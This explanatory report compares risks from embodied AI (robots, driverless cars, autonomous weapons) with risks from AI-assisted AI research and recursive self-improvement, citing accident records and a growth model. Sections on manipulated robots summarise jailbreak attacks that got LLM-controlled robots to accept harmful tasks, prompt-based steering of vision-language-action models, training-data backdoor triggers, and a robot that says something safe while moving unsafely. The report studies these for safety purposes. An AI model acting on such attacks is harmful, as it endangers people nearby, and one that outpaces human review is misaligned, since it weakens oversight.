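# The Relative Priority of Risks from Embodied AI and from AI-Assisted AI Research

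## What are the two risks, and what does it mean to put one first?

The first risk is harm from embodied AI, which is artificial intelligence (AI) that acts in the physical world through machines such as robots, driverless vehicles and autonomous weapons. The second comes from AI-assisted AI research, one of several names for using AI to design, train and test new AI. This can speed up the development of more capable AI until people cannot properly check one system before the next arrives. Governments, researchers and charitable funders have limited staff and money for either risk, and people who work on AI safety disagree about which deserves more of them. Some of that disagreement is about facts, such as how much AI can speed up research, but a fair amount comes from people using the same words for different things.

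### Embodied AI

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) defines embodied AI as AI that is grounded in the physical world and learns through perception and action. The paper describes it as combining two older kinds of system, with the body of a classical robot and the autonomy of a software agent. A classical robot, such as the jointed arm on a car assembly line, has little autonomy because it repeats movements that engineers programmed. A software agent, such as a coding agent, pursues a goal over many steps by writing files, running programs and reacting to the results, all without a body. One of the paper's examples of embodied AI is a robot that unpacks groceries with little prior context. This robot couldn't rely on a fixed list of movements, because the bags and cupboards differ every time.

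Many of the newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a user's instructions into movement. It does this by predicting the next small piece of motion, much as a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment.

The line between embodied AI and classical robotics is blurry. ISO's international standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with powered parts and some degree of autonomy, which moves around, handles things or positions them. This covers both the assembly-line arm and the grocery robot. A draft revision from ISO classifies robots by mechanical structure and by intended use (industrial, service or medical), but not by whether their behaviour comes from written rules or from training. Perlo and colleagues concede that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term. The distinction still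 matters because safety testing depends on it. Engineers can check a fixed program against a known set of situations in a fenced-off cell, but a trained model will eventually have to work in a kitchen or street where nobody has tested it.

Autonomous weapons count as embodied AI, although Perlo and colleagues mostly set them aside to focus on civilian uses. A program that damages a power station over a computer network is not embodied AI, even though the damage is physical, because the AI has no machine of its own through which it senses and acts.

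### AI-assisted AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists four steps in AI research: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and assembling data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Automation can mean anything from using AI to suggest hypotheses to handing all four steps to teams of AI systems. AI research also includes safety research, so the automation that creates the risk could produce some of the tools for reducing it.

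The degrees of automation matter more than the bare fact of it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025, and 17 of them described roughly the same path. It has three stages:

- AI as a tool. It makes researchers faster, but they still do the research and check what comes out.
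- AI as a collaborator. It takes over whole sub-tasks, while people keep hold of the direction.
- Full automation. AI runs complete research cycles by itself, from the idea to the result and on to the next idea.

The stages differ in how much people hand over to AI, and speed is a poor guide to the stage. One researcher in the study expected a fivefold gain in coding speed from a tool, and a gain of three to five times from a collaborator.

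By late 2026 the leading companies are well into collaboration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, though large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to follow up. Over six months, they also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

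The three stages describe who does the work but not who checks it, which may matter more for safety. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement and sorted them by how the changes are checked. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite is used to judge the changes, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. A company could hand nearly all its research to AI and still examine every result, or hand over one small component and examine nothing. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the published work has a human on the loop. They add that outsiders can see only what the leading companies choose to publish about their internal practice, so the survey is most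 likely to miss the most advanced cases.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which is in turn better at building AI. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes this passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* without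 its closing condition.

*Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, keeps the condition in that last sentence, that the machine must be "docile enough". So the worry about control was there from the beginning. But Good was hardly warning against the project. He opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

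Good's argument is weaker than the word "unquestionably" suggests, and Yudkowsky notes that many people have since questioned that word. The argument shows that a sufficiently clever machine could design a better one, but not how much better, how long the work would take, or whether each step would be harder than the one before. Researchers use models of growth in AI research to try to answer these questions. The argument also starts from a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task, but AI-assisted AI research can begin to matter much earlier. Field and colleagues suggest that the critical milestone may be AI that can do the work of today's AI researchers, which is a less demanding standard than Good's.

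*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might go from human-level to far beyond it, explains that the "self" in "self-improvement" is purely structural. The process of improvement feeds back into itself, which doesn't require a single program to rewrite its own code. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats the loop as a property of a whole research system, not of an isolated agent. For example, the loop might run through a company where engineers set a goal, coding agents write and run the experiments, automatic tests pick the best results, managers approve a large training run, and the new model becomes the next coding agent. A regulator who looked only for a self-rewriting program would miss this loop.

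The opposite mistake is to see recursion in every AI that improves something. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) counts an improvement as recursive only if it makes the research process itself better. An agent that makes training code more efficient has improved a product of that process, but the process is no more efficient than before. This distinction is less clear than it looks, because more efficient training may lead to a better model, which may then be used in the research. *ReSI* (2026) borrows a similar distinction from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A system can modify itself, or improve within a fixed algorithm, without being recursive. Recursion requires each version to be better at optimising the versions after it.

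Whether recursive self-improvement has already started depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues think that weak loops are arguably running now, citing AI that helps design hardware and automatic tuning of training settings. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says this has not happened. These positions are compatible. The broad definition is more useful for comparing risks, and it allows for a loop in which people still do much of the work. Claims of full automation or an intelligence explosion need further evidence.

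### What "priority" covers

Different people face different versions of the question of which risk should come first. Regulators decide what to watch and require, researchers what to study, and funders what to pay for. Specialists' advice reflects these differences. On AI-assisted research, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether they are automating safety work as fast as capabilities work, that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, and that outside organisations make estimates from public sources. On embodied AI, Perlo and colleagues ask for mandatory testing and certification, and for clearer rules about who is liable for damage.

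These resources do not all move easily from one risk to the other. A vehicle inspector lacks the legal power and the expertise to audit training runs at an AI company, but a foundation can redirect its next grant within months. One can therefore consistently think that a transport agency should concentrate on driverless cars and a foundation on automated AI research. Ranking the risks also does not settle how to divide a budget, because the best use of the next grant may still be work on the lesser risk.

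Six criteria matter for all of these decisions: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, when it would happen, whether people could reverse it, how much others are already doing about it, and whether more effort would help.

The likelihoods of the two risks are hard to compare because the evidence for each is different in kind. Embodied machines already work among people, so investigators can count accidents. They can assess the risk of automated research leading to a loss of control only by reasoning through a chain of steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. They separate three claims: that AI can assist research, that the resulting improvements make AI better at assisting, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI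 on code and research tasks mainly support the first. But a lack of past accidents is not very reassuring when the event would be the first of its kind.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a disaster's severity from its reversibility by asking whether people could recover from it, however large it is. They reserve the worst category for human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A death caused by a driverless car is irreversible for the victim, but society can take the cars off the road the next day. The comparison of priorities depends on whether society can recover.

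Timing includes how long preparation takes as well as when the harm will occur. If a danger is five years away and the institutions to handle it take eight years to build, work on them is already late. People can learn from the early cases of a harm that has begun, an advantage they lack with a harm still to come.

The remaining criteria, existing effort and the value of adding to it, concern the work on each risk rather than the danger itself. Writers on each side are least helpful here, because specialists tend to find their own subject neglected. Perlo and colleagues call the risks of embodied AI critically understudied, and Chan and colleagues find significant gaps in the data on research automation. Both claims can be true, but we can't tell from them which gap is larger. Someone who believes that automated research is the greater danger may still fund robot safety because they think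 an extra million dollars would achieve more there.

### A case that belongs to both

Suppose a company builds a vision-language-action model for warehouse robots. Coding agents do much of the research by writing most of the training software, generating the simulated warehouses where the model practises, and selecting the version with the best score. One of the robots then mistakes a crouching worker for a box and injures her.

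The most useful way to classify such a case is by the failure that caused the harm. If the company skipped an on-site test or let the arm move too fast near people, the injury counts as a harm from embodied AI, regardless of who or what wrote the training code. If instead the agents produced a new version every day, the company's reviewers fell behind, and an unexamined flaw reached the whole fleet, the failure was in the research process. The injury then counts as a harm from AI-assisted AI research, even though a robot struck the worker. If the harm required both failures, the case is evidence that the risks interact and should not count toward ranking either one above the other.

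Cases that involve both risks will probably become more common. Genewein and colleagues include robot bodies among the designs that AI could improve for its successors, and Perlo and colleagues list "recursive" design of embodied AI among the ways the technology could do economic harm. Anthropic expects that robotics might quickly follow if AI research becomes fully recursive.

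## What harm can AI do through machines, and how much has it done?

A robot carries out an instruction in a long series of steps, and it can go wrong at most of them. For example, it might mistake a crouching worker for a box. Following one instruction through these steps is the simplest way to see how robots hurt people.

### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put a glass of milk on the table. The robot's vision-language-action model predicts a first small movement, perhaps moving the hand a few millimetres and tightening the grip slightly. Control software turns the prediction into motor commands. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the model predicts the next movement. This cycle repeats many times before the glass reaches the table.

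*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides such a machine into four layers. The bottom layer consists of the sensors, motors and power supply. The second is the system software that passes signals around, the third is the model that chooses actions, and the top layer is the cloud services that train the model, gather data from the robots and send out updates. Faults rarely stay in the layer where they begin. A false reading from a laser sensor can lead to a wrong estimate of where the wall is, then a bad plan, then a collision.

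An attacker can manipulate an AI-controlled machine in several ways. They can word an instruction so that the model disregards its safety training (a "jailbreak"). They can also alter the scene in front of the cameras. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, gives the example of small visual changes that make a driverless car misread a stop sign. Finally, an attacker can tamper with the training data so that the robot behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the testers don't know what the trigger is.

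The robot can also fail without an attacker. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid that understands an instruction and follows it by putting a full glass on a tilted table, without working out that the glass will slide. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that this is a general problem, because a plan in words leaves out the force, friction and timing that determine whether a movement is safe. For example, a push that slides an empty crate can topple a full one. So an inspector who approves a plan, or even a movement, has approved it only for the conditions of the test.

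Small errors can also grow. If the shoulder of a one-metre arm is off by one degree, the hand is off by nearly two centimetres. The cameras should usually catch such errors, but if the model has misjudged where the glass is, its next predictions build on the mistake. Ma and colleagues add that a robot's vision system seldom passes its uncertainty to the system that controls movement. The robot then continues at full speed when it should slow down and look again.

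Developers train many robots partly in simulation, where practice is inexpensive and nobody gets hurt. But simulated light, floors and people differ from real ones, a difference roboticists call the "reality gap". For example, a robot may have practised a task a million times without ever encountering a wet floor.

Hardware failures can also cause harm. If a joint jams on an assembly-line arm, someone can cut the power. That helps much less with a two-legged robot, which needs power to keep its balance. In a mid-2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms). The German company Neura Robotics has built its humanoid to collapse onto itself if it can't recover its balance, and the Californian firm Dexmate has avoided the problem by using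 wheels.

### Four kinds of harm

Injury is only one of the harms that Perlo and colleagues attribute to embodied AI. They sort them into four kinds:

| Kind | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate attacks and accidents | A swarm of robots gets jammed and runs people over while freeing itself |
| Informational | Loss of privacy, misinformation | A home robot records what its owner does without consent |
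| Economic | Lost jobs, inequality, concentration of power | The rich buy fleets of robots that everyone else has to rent |
| Social | Bias, unclear liability, lack of trust, unhealthy attachment | A robot surgeon removes a healthy organ and nobody knows who should pay |

A body adds more to some of these harms than to others. A robot can injure someone directly, which a chatbot can't. It can also follow its owner around the house, while a fixed camera sees only one room. A body adds less to misinformation, though people may believe a helpful robot in their kitchen more readily than a website.

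The economic harms are different because they mostly come from robots that work well. A warehouse robot that never injures anyone could still put the warehouse's staff out of work, and safety testing would not prevent that. Perlo and colleagues also worry that employers would have less reason to listen to workers they no longer need.

Many entries in the taxonomy are forecasts, as the paper makes clear. Physical harm has the best record of actual cases, but the quality of that evidence varies greatly between types of machine.

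### Experiments on manipulated robots

The best-known experiment on jailbroken robots is already old by the field's standards. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested a language model for self-driving, a wheeled research robot and a commercial robot dog. They assumed a different attacker for each system, ranging from one who knew everything about its inner workings to one who could only send it messages. An automated program then searched for wordings that would get the systems to accept harmful tasks, such as deliberately colliding with people. Its success rate often reached 100%.

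This showed that the safety training of 2024 language models did not carry over to the robots that ran on them, but it did not measure how much damage the robots could do. A robot dog that accepts a harmful command may still be too clumsy to complete the task. All three systems also used models that are now obsolete.

Newer work suggests that better refusals won't be enough. Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, attacked models that produce movements directly and found that text at the start of a task could steer commonly used models to any movement in their range. The effect often lasted well into the task. The target movement didn't have to sound dangerous. A filter that looks for harmful language would miss "move the hand forward", which is harmful if the hand holds a knife and somebody is standing there. Ma and colleagues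 describe a related weakness, in which a robot gives a safe answer in words but makes the unsafe movement anyway.

### Industrial robots

The accidents on record have more ordinary causes. Industrial robots have the longest history, but most are classical robots, so their accidents are a baseline for embodied AI more than a measure of its harm. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, fewer than two a year.

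The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a typical case from 2018. A 63-year-old man went into a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the machines so he could check the repair. He watched two cycles. During the third, he stepped into the path of one of the robots, which came down on his head. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019 case in which a worker went inside a machine to fix a laser, closed the safety door behind him, and was struck by the arm.

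Ronald Adams, a mechanic at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan, died in April 2025 when a robot arm pinned him against a conveyor. According to Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian report on the lawsuit, his family alleges that someone had used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism. Two days earlier, another worker had reported that the system was moving while in test mode. The machine's supplier blames Stellantis for not following safe working procedures.

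In these cases a person was inside the robot's workspace, usually to repair something, while the robot could still move. A smarter robot might have noticed the person and stopped. But companies will also let smarter robots out of their cages, which puts many more people within their reach. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. The robots may not have caused these injuries by striking people, since a warehouse that brings in robots may also make its workers go faster.

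### Humanoids

Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had killed or seriously hurt someone. They have an interest in saying so, but the public incidents from that year are broadly consistent with their claim.

The most widely seen incident took place at an amusement park in China. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) describes a video, which NBC News shared on June 8, of a robot performing martial arts moves to music in a crowd. The robot turns and kicks a child, who clutches his chest and sits down. Chinese state media reported that the park paused the show and that the child was not seriously hurt.

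Several more followed. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026), a November round-up, includes another performance in China, where a 35-kilogram robot swung round and hit a child in the face. In September a humanoid kicked the remote control out of its developer's hand, without injuring him. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* covers this case and one in a Russian electronics shop, where a robot flailed at a customer who had pushed it. The Russian robot may have been following a program, reacting to a contact sensor or obeying someone with a remote control, and it is impossible to tell which from the footage.

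The dancing robots were probably playing back a routine without detecting that a child was there. If so, the main failure was that the organisers let a crowd stand within kicking distance.

The lack of serious injuries is only mildly reassuring, because humanoids have spent so little time near people. In mid-2026, the American company Agility's humanoids at a car-parts factory worked inside a Plexiglas cage. Agility presented a model for work close to people only that September, as Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports. Nobody has published the most useful figure, injuries per hour of humanoid work among people.

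### Driver assistance

People have died in crashes involving cars that use AI, but it is hard to work out what caused the deaths. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving, steer and brake while a person is supposed to watch the road and stay ready to take over. People are bad at this. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that supervising a machine is monotonous, so attention drifts, and that many drivers trust the system too much.

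On June 19, 2026, a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation. NHTSA has begun nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, according to *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further fatal cases from the regulator's filings.

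The only total count of deaths linked to Tesla's Autopilot is unofficial. Tesla Deaths' *Digital record of Tesla crashes resulting in death* lists 65 up to October 2025, two of them involving Full Self-Driving. It includes both confirmed cases and cases where someone has claimed that the system was on.

Carmakers must report a fatal crash if a driver-assistance system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a reported crash is not necessarily the system's fault. UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* makes this point about an August 2026 collision in which a Tesla crossed a grass median and killed an oncoming driver. The system had been on shortly before the crash, but the driver may have taken over before impact.

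A system can also be involved in a crash while doing roughly what its designers intended. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped on freeways in October 2025 before other vehicles hit them. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill, in which case stopping the car is the normal response. Outsiders can't tell which, because Tesla redacted its account of each crash and the software version as confidential business information.

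Driver assistance has been involved in dozens of deaths, but nobody knows how many of those it caused or how many others it prevented. To find out, researchers would need the distance people drove with the system on and the crash rate of similar drivers on similar roads without it.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have better data, at least for one company. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel and publishes how far they drive. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles in five US areas. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places:

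| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Over the whole distance, this comes to roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 that human drivers would have had. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures are about 3 and 58.

Waymo produced these figures about its own product, so their assumptions need scrutiny. The most questionable is that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury comparison has no such adjustment.

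IIHS did an independent check using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies have to report scrapes that a person would ignore, so the researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% below. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though on few miles. The full paper, *Rise of the machines*, found that driverless cars seldom struck the other vehicle or contributed most to the crash.

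Critics have some fair objections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars stayed off freeways during the IIHS study and often drive empty, which leaves fewer people inside to be hurt. Empty cars can't explain all of the improvement, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, who are just as exposed to an empty car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the complaint that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Some of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking, which human drivers could also have.

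The right comparison depends on the question. To know whether robotaxis have made the roads safer, we should compare them with the drivers actually on those roads, including drunk ones. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional in a new car needs a narrower comparison, and the safety gap would presumably be smaller.

Infobae also reports that Waymo's cars had 797 crashes in six months. The federal definition of a crash covers any physical contact, so this total can include very minor ones. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the speed changed by less than one mile per hour.

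Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and roughly 40,000 people die on the roads. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce three or four deaths, so few that one crash with several victims could change the result.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence on any kind of embodied AI, and it shows that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people than the human drivers they replace. We can't assume the same of Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

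### Autonomous weapons

Unlike the machines discussed so far, which hurt people when something goes wrong, weapons are meant to hurt people. Perlo and colleagues note that armies have used AI-controlled drones to kill, but that fully autonomous military robots are not yet common in combat.

The most cited early case is from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters there in 2020. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any of them had picked a target by itself and killed someone.

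The war in Ukraine shows how much harm AI-controlled drones could do. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones caused close to 30% of civilian casualties there in January 2025, more than any other weapon. People steered most of these drones by video, so the figure does not measure harm from AI. But software can take over the last part of such a flight after a pilot has chosen the target. A strict definition of an autonomous weapon would exclude a death caused this way, while a definition of embodied AI as anything that senses and acts through a machine would probably include it. Investigators would struggle to apply either definition, because wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program made the final decision.

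Excluding weapons, the known deaths from embodied AI number in the dozens, nearly all in cars with a human driver, and driverless taxis appear to prevent injuries overall. The total could be far higher if weapons are counted, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Technical progress should make robotaxis hit fewer pedestrians, but it will make weapons kill more of the people they are aimed at, even if they spare more bystanders.

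### Why most of the harm is local, and when it isn't

A robot can only injure people it can reach. It has one body, a limited battery and a top speed, and the people nearby can often hold it down or press a stop button, as the shop staff in Russia did. When one robot breaks, others usually keep working normally. For these reasons, most accidents have only a few victims.

A robot can sometimes cause harm far beyond its own reach. One that handles toxic chemicals, for example, could cause a leak that spreads. More generally, robots of the same model share software. The cloud layer that Feng and colleagues describe connects whole fleets to the same models and updates, so a flaw in that layer can affect all of them at once.

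In a hypothetical fleet of a million robots, each has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, the fleet will average about one a day. More than a third of days will have none, and a day with ten or more will come about once in 25,000 years. A repair team and a local hospital can cope with faults at that rate.

If the company sent out a bad update that caused the same fault in a tenth of the robots, 100,000 faults would occur at once. That is as many as the independent faults would produce in 274 years, and more than any city's ambulances could handle.

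The average fault rate can be the same with or without this risk. If the robots never fail independently, but a bad update of this kind has a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening on any day, each robot has the same daily risk as before, one in a million, and the fleet still averages one fault a day. An inspector who tested single robots would see no difference between this fleet and the earlier one. The danger comes from how the faults are linked, so the inspector would have to examine what the robots share.

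A million robots is not an extravagant assumption. Morgan Stanley's researchers, whom Mint cites, project a billion humanoids by 2050.

Something similar has already happened on a small scale. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of busy roads in Wuhan. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had a little over 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so close to a tenth of the fleet failed together. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report from 100 days later, the cause was lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, not an update, and the cars fell back on their lowest-risk response, which was to stop where they were.

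Stopping is sensible for a single car that can't proceed safely, but a hundred cars stopped on ring roads and flyovers become obstacles. The Chinese report describes several rear-end collisions, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought any help. Police said that nobody was injured, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China stopped issuing robotaxi permits for several months and resumed in July.

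Luckily, the fault in Wuhan made the cars stop, which gave other drivers some chance to avoid them. Drivers would not have had that chance if a hundred cars had accelerated. An attacker who gained control of a company's update system could choose both the fault and the time of day.

Companies can limit the damage from bad updates by sending them out in stages. If the company in the invented example had tried its update on 10,000 robots first, about 1,000 would have failed before anyone stopped the rollout. Staging only works if the flaw appears quickly, and a flaw set off by a hidden trigger in the training data might not. Staging would not have helped in Wuhan either, because all the cars depended on the same connection. For that kind of failure, each car has to be able to get off the road safely without help, which a draft Chinese safety standard now requires.

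## Would AI that does AI research speed up progress, and why would that be dangerous?

Unlike cars and robot arms, AI-assisted AI research has no accident record, because writing training code doesn't hurt anyone by itself. The harm would come from the AI that the research produces, and from how soon it arrives. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether using AI for research speeds up AI progress. It may not, because a team could produce ten times as much code and still wait just as long for its next good idea.

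### A model of the feedback loop

Economists who study innovation have a simple way to describe research that builds on its own results. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much performance a company gets from a given amount of computing power, or "compute". If A doubles, the company can do the same job with half the computers. Let R be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

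The constant k only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort turns into extra progress. It may well be below 1, since different teams often try the same idea. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 52%. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder research gets as the easy ideas run out. If β is 0.5, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%.

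While people do the research, a company has to keep adding researchers just to keep the same pace. With these values, it needs 78% more effort for every doubling of its software.

The situation changes if AI does the research, because AI researchers are programs. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises.

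Researchers usually express this condition in terms of the returns to software research, r = λ/β, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling of software adds more research effort than the next doubling requires, so progress accelerates.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it:

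| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 107% | 84 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 45 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 71% | 20 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times more efficient. With r at 1.2, the second doubling takes 5.6 months and the third 5.2, so people would have years to notice and respond. With r at 2, the sixth doubling takes about a month and the tenth about eight days. Taken literally, the model then predicts infinitely efficient software before the end of the 21st month. That is impossible, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to slow progress before then.

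r alone doesn't determine the pace. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last.

An r below 1 is also less reassuring than it seems. Suppose the switch from people to AI immediately multiplies research effort by ten, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5. The growth rate jumps to 2.5 times its old value, then declines so slowly that software improves 10,000-fold before growth returns to its original rate.

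*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses a simpler equation, in which an AI's research capability grows in proportion to its current level. This is the case where r equals 1, and capability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Lermen acknowledges that the inputs to AI research were already growing exponentially. So the equation alone gives no reason to expect the doubling time to shrink, which would require r to be above 1.

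### What r might be

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated r from the history of several kinds of software. They got about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, modelled the size of a possible intelligence explosion using values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.

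That range covers everything from a loop that soon fades to one that runs away within two years. The range is hard to narrow because companies usually hired researchers and bought computers at the same time, so their records don't show clearly which produced the gains. The historical estimates are also based on human researchers, and AI researchers might duplicate each other's work more than people do, especially if they are all copies of one model, which would lower λ. The middle value of 1.2 is a reasonable guess, but it is too close to 1 to support a confident prediction either way.

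### Compute, data and judgement

In the model, research consists only of thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, which need chips. If a company doubles its number of AI researchers without buying more chips, each has half as much compute for testing ideas. Better software reduces the compute that some experiments need, which eases the problem but doesn't remove it. An idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers still need compute for large tests.

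Compute also drives progress directly. Lermen cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. Together they double "effective compute" roughly every 3.7 months. If AI made algorithms improve twice as fast but computing capacity kept growing at the same rate, the combined doubling time would fall to about 2.5 months, so overall progress would be only 47% faster. More chips would require more factories and power stations, which people still have to build unless an industrial explosion comes first.

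OpenAI has some evidence that its researchers would rather lose a given share of their team's staff than the same share of its compute. In a survey for its November 2026 report on research acceleration, the company asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of staff or, in a separate question, 30% of compute.

Data may be another limit. AI learns most readily from problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns that gains on such problems may not carry over to work with no clear right answer. In that case, AI might become very good at making training code run faster without getting much better at deciding what to train.

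Researchers call that kind of judgement "research taste", and people have kept their clearest advantage there. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes who came up with the main ideas behind two recent OpenAI models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, staff on the main stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the same group said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher's idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. But two months is a short time for even this much to change, and one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

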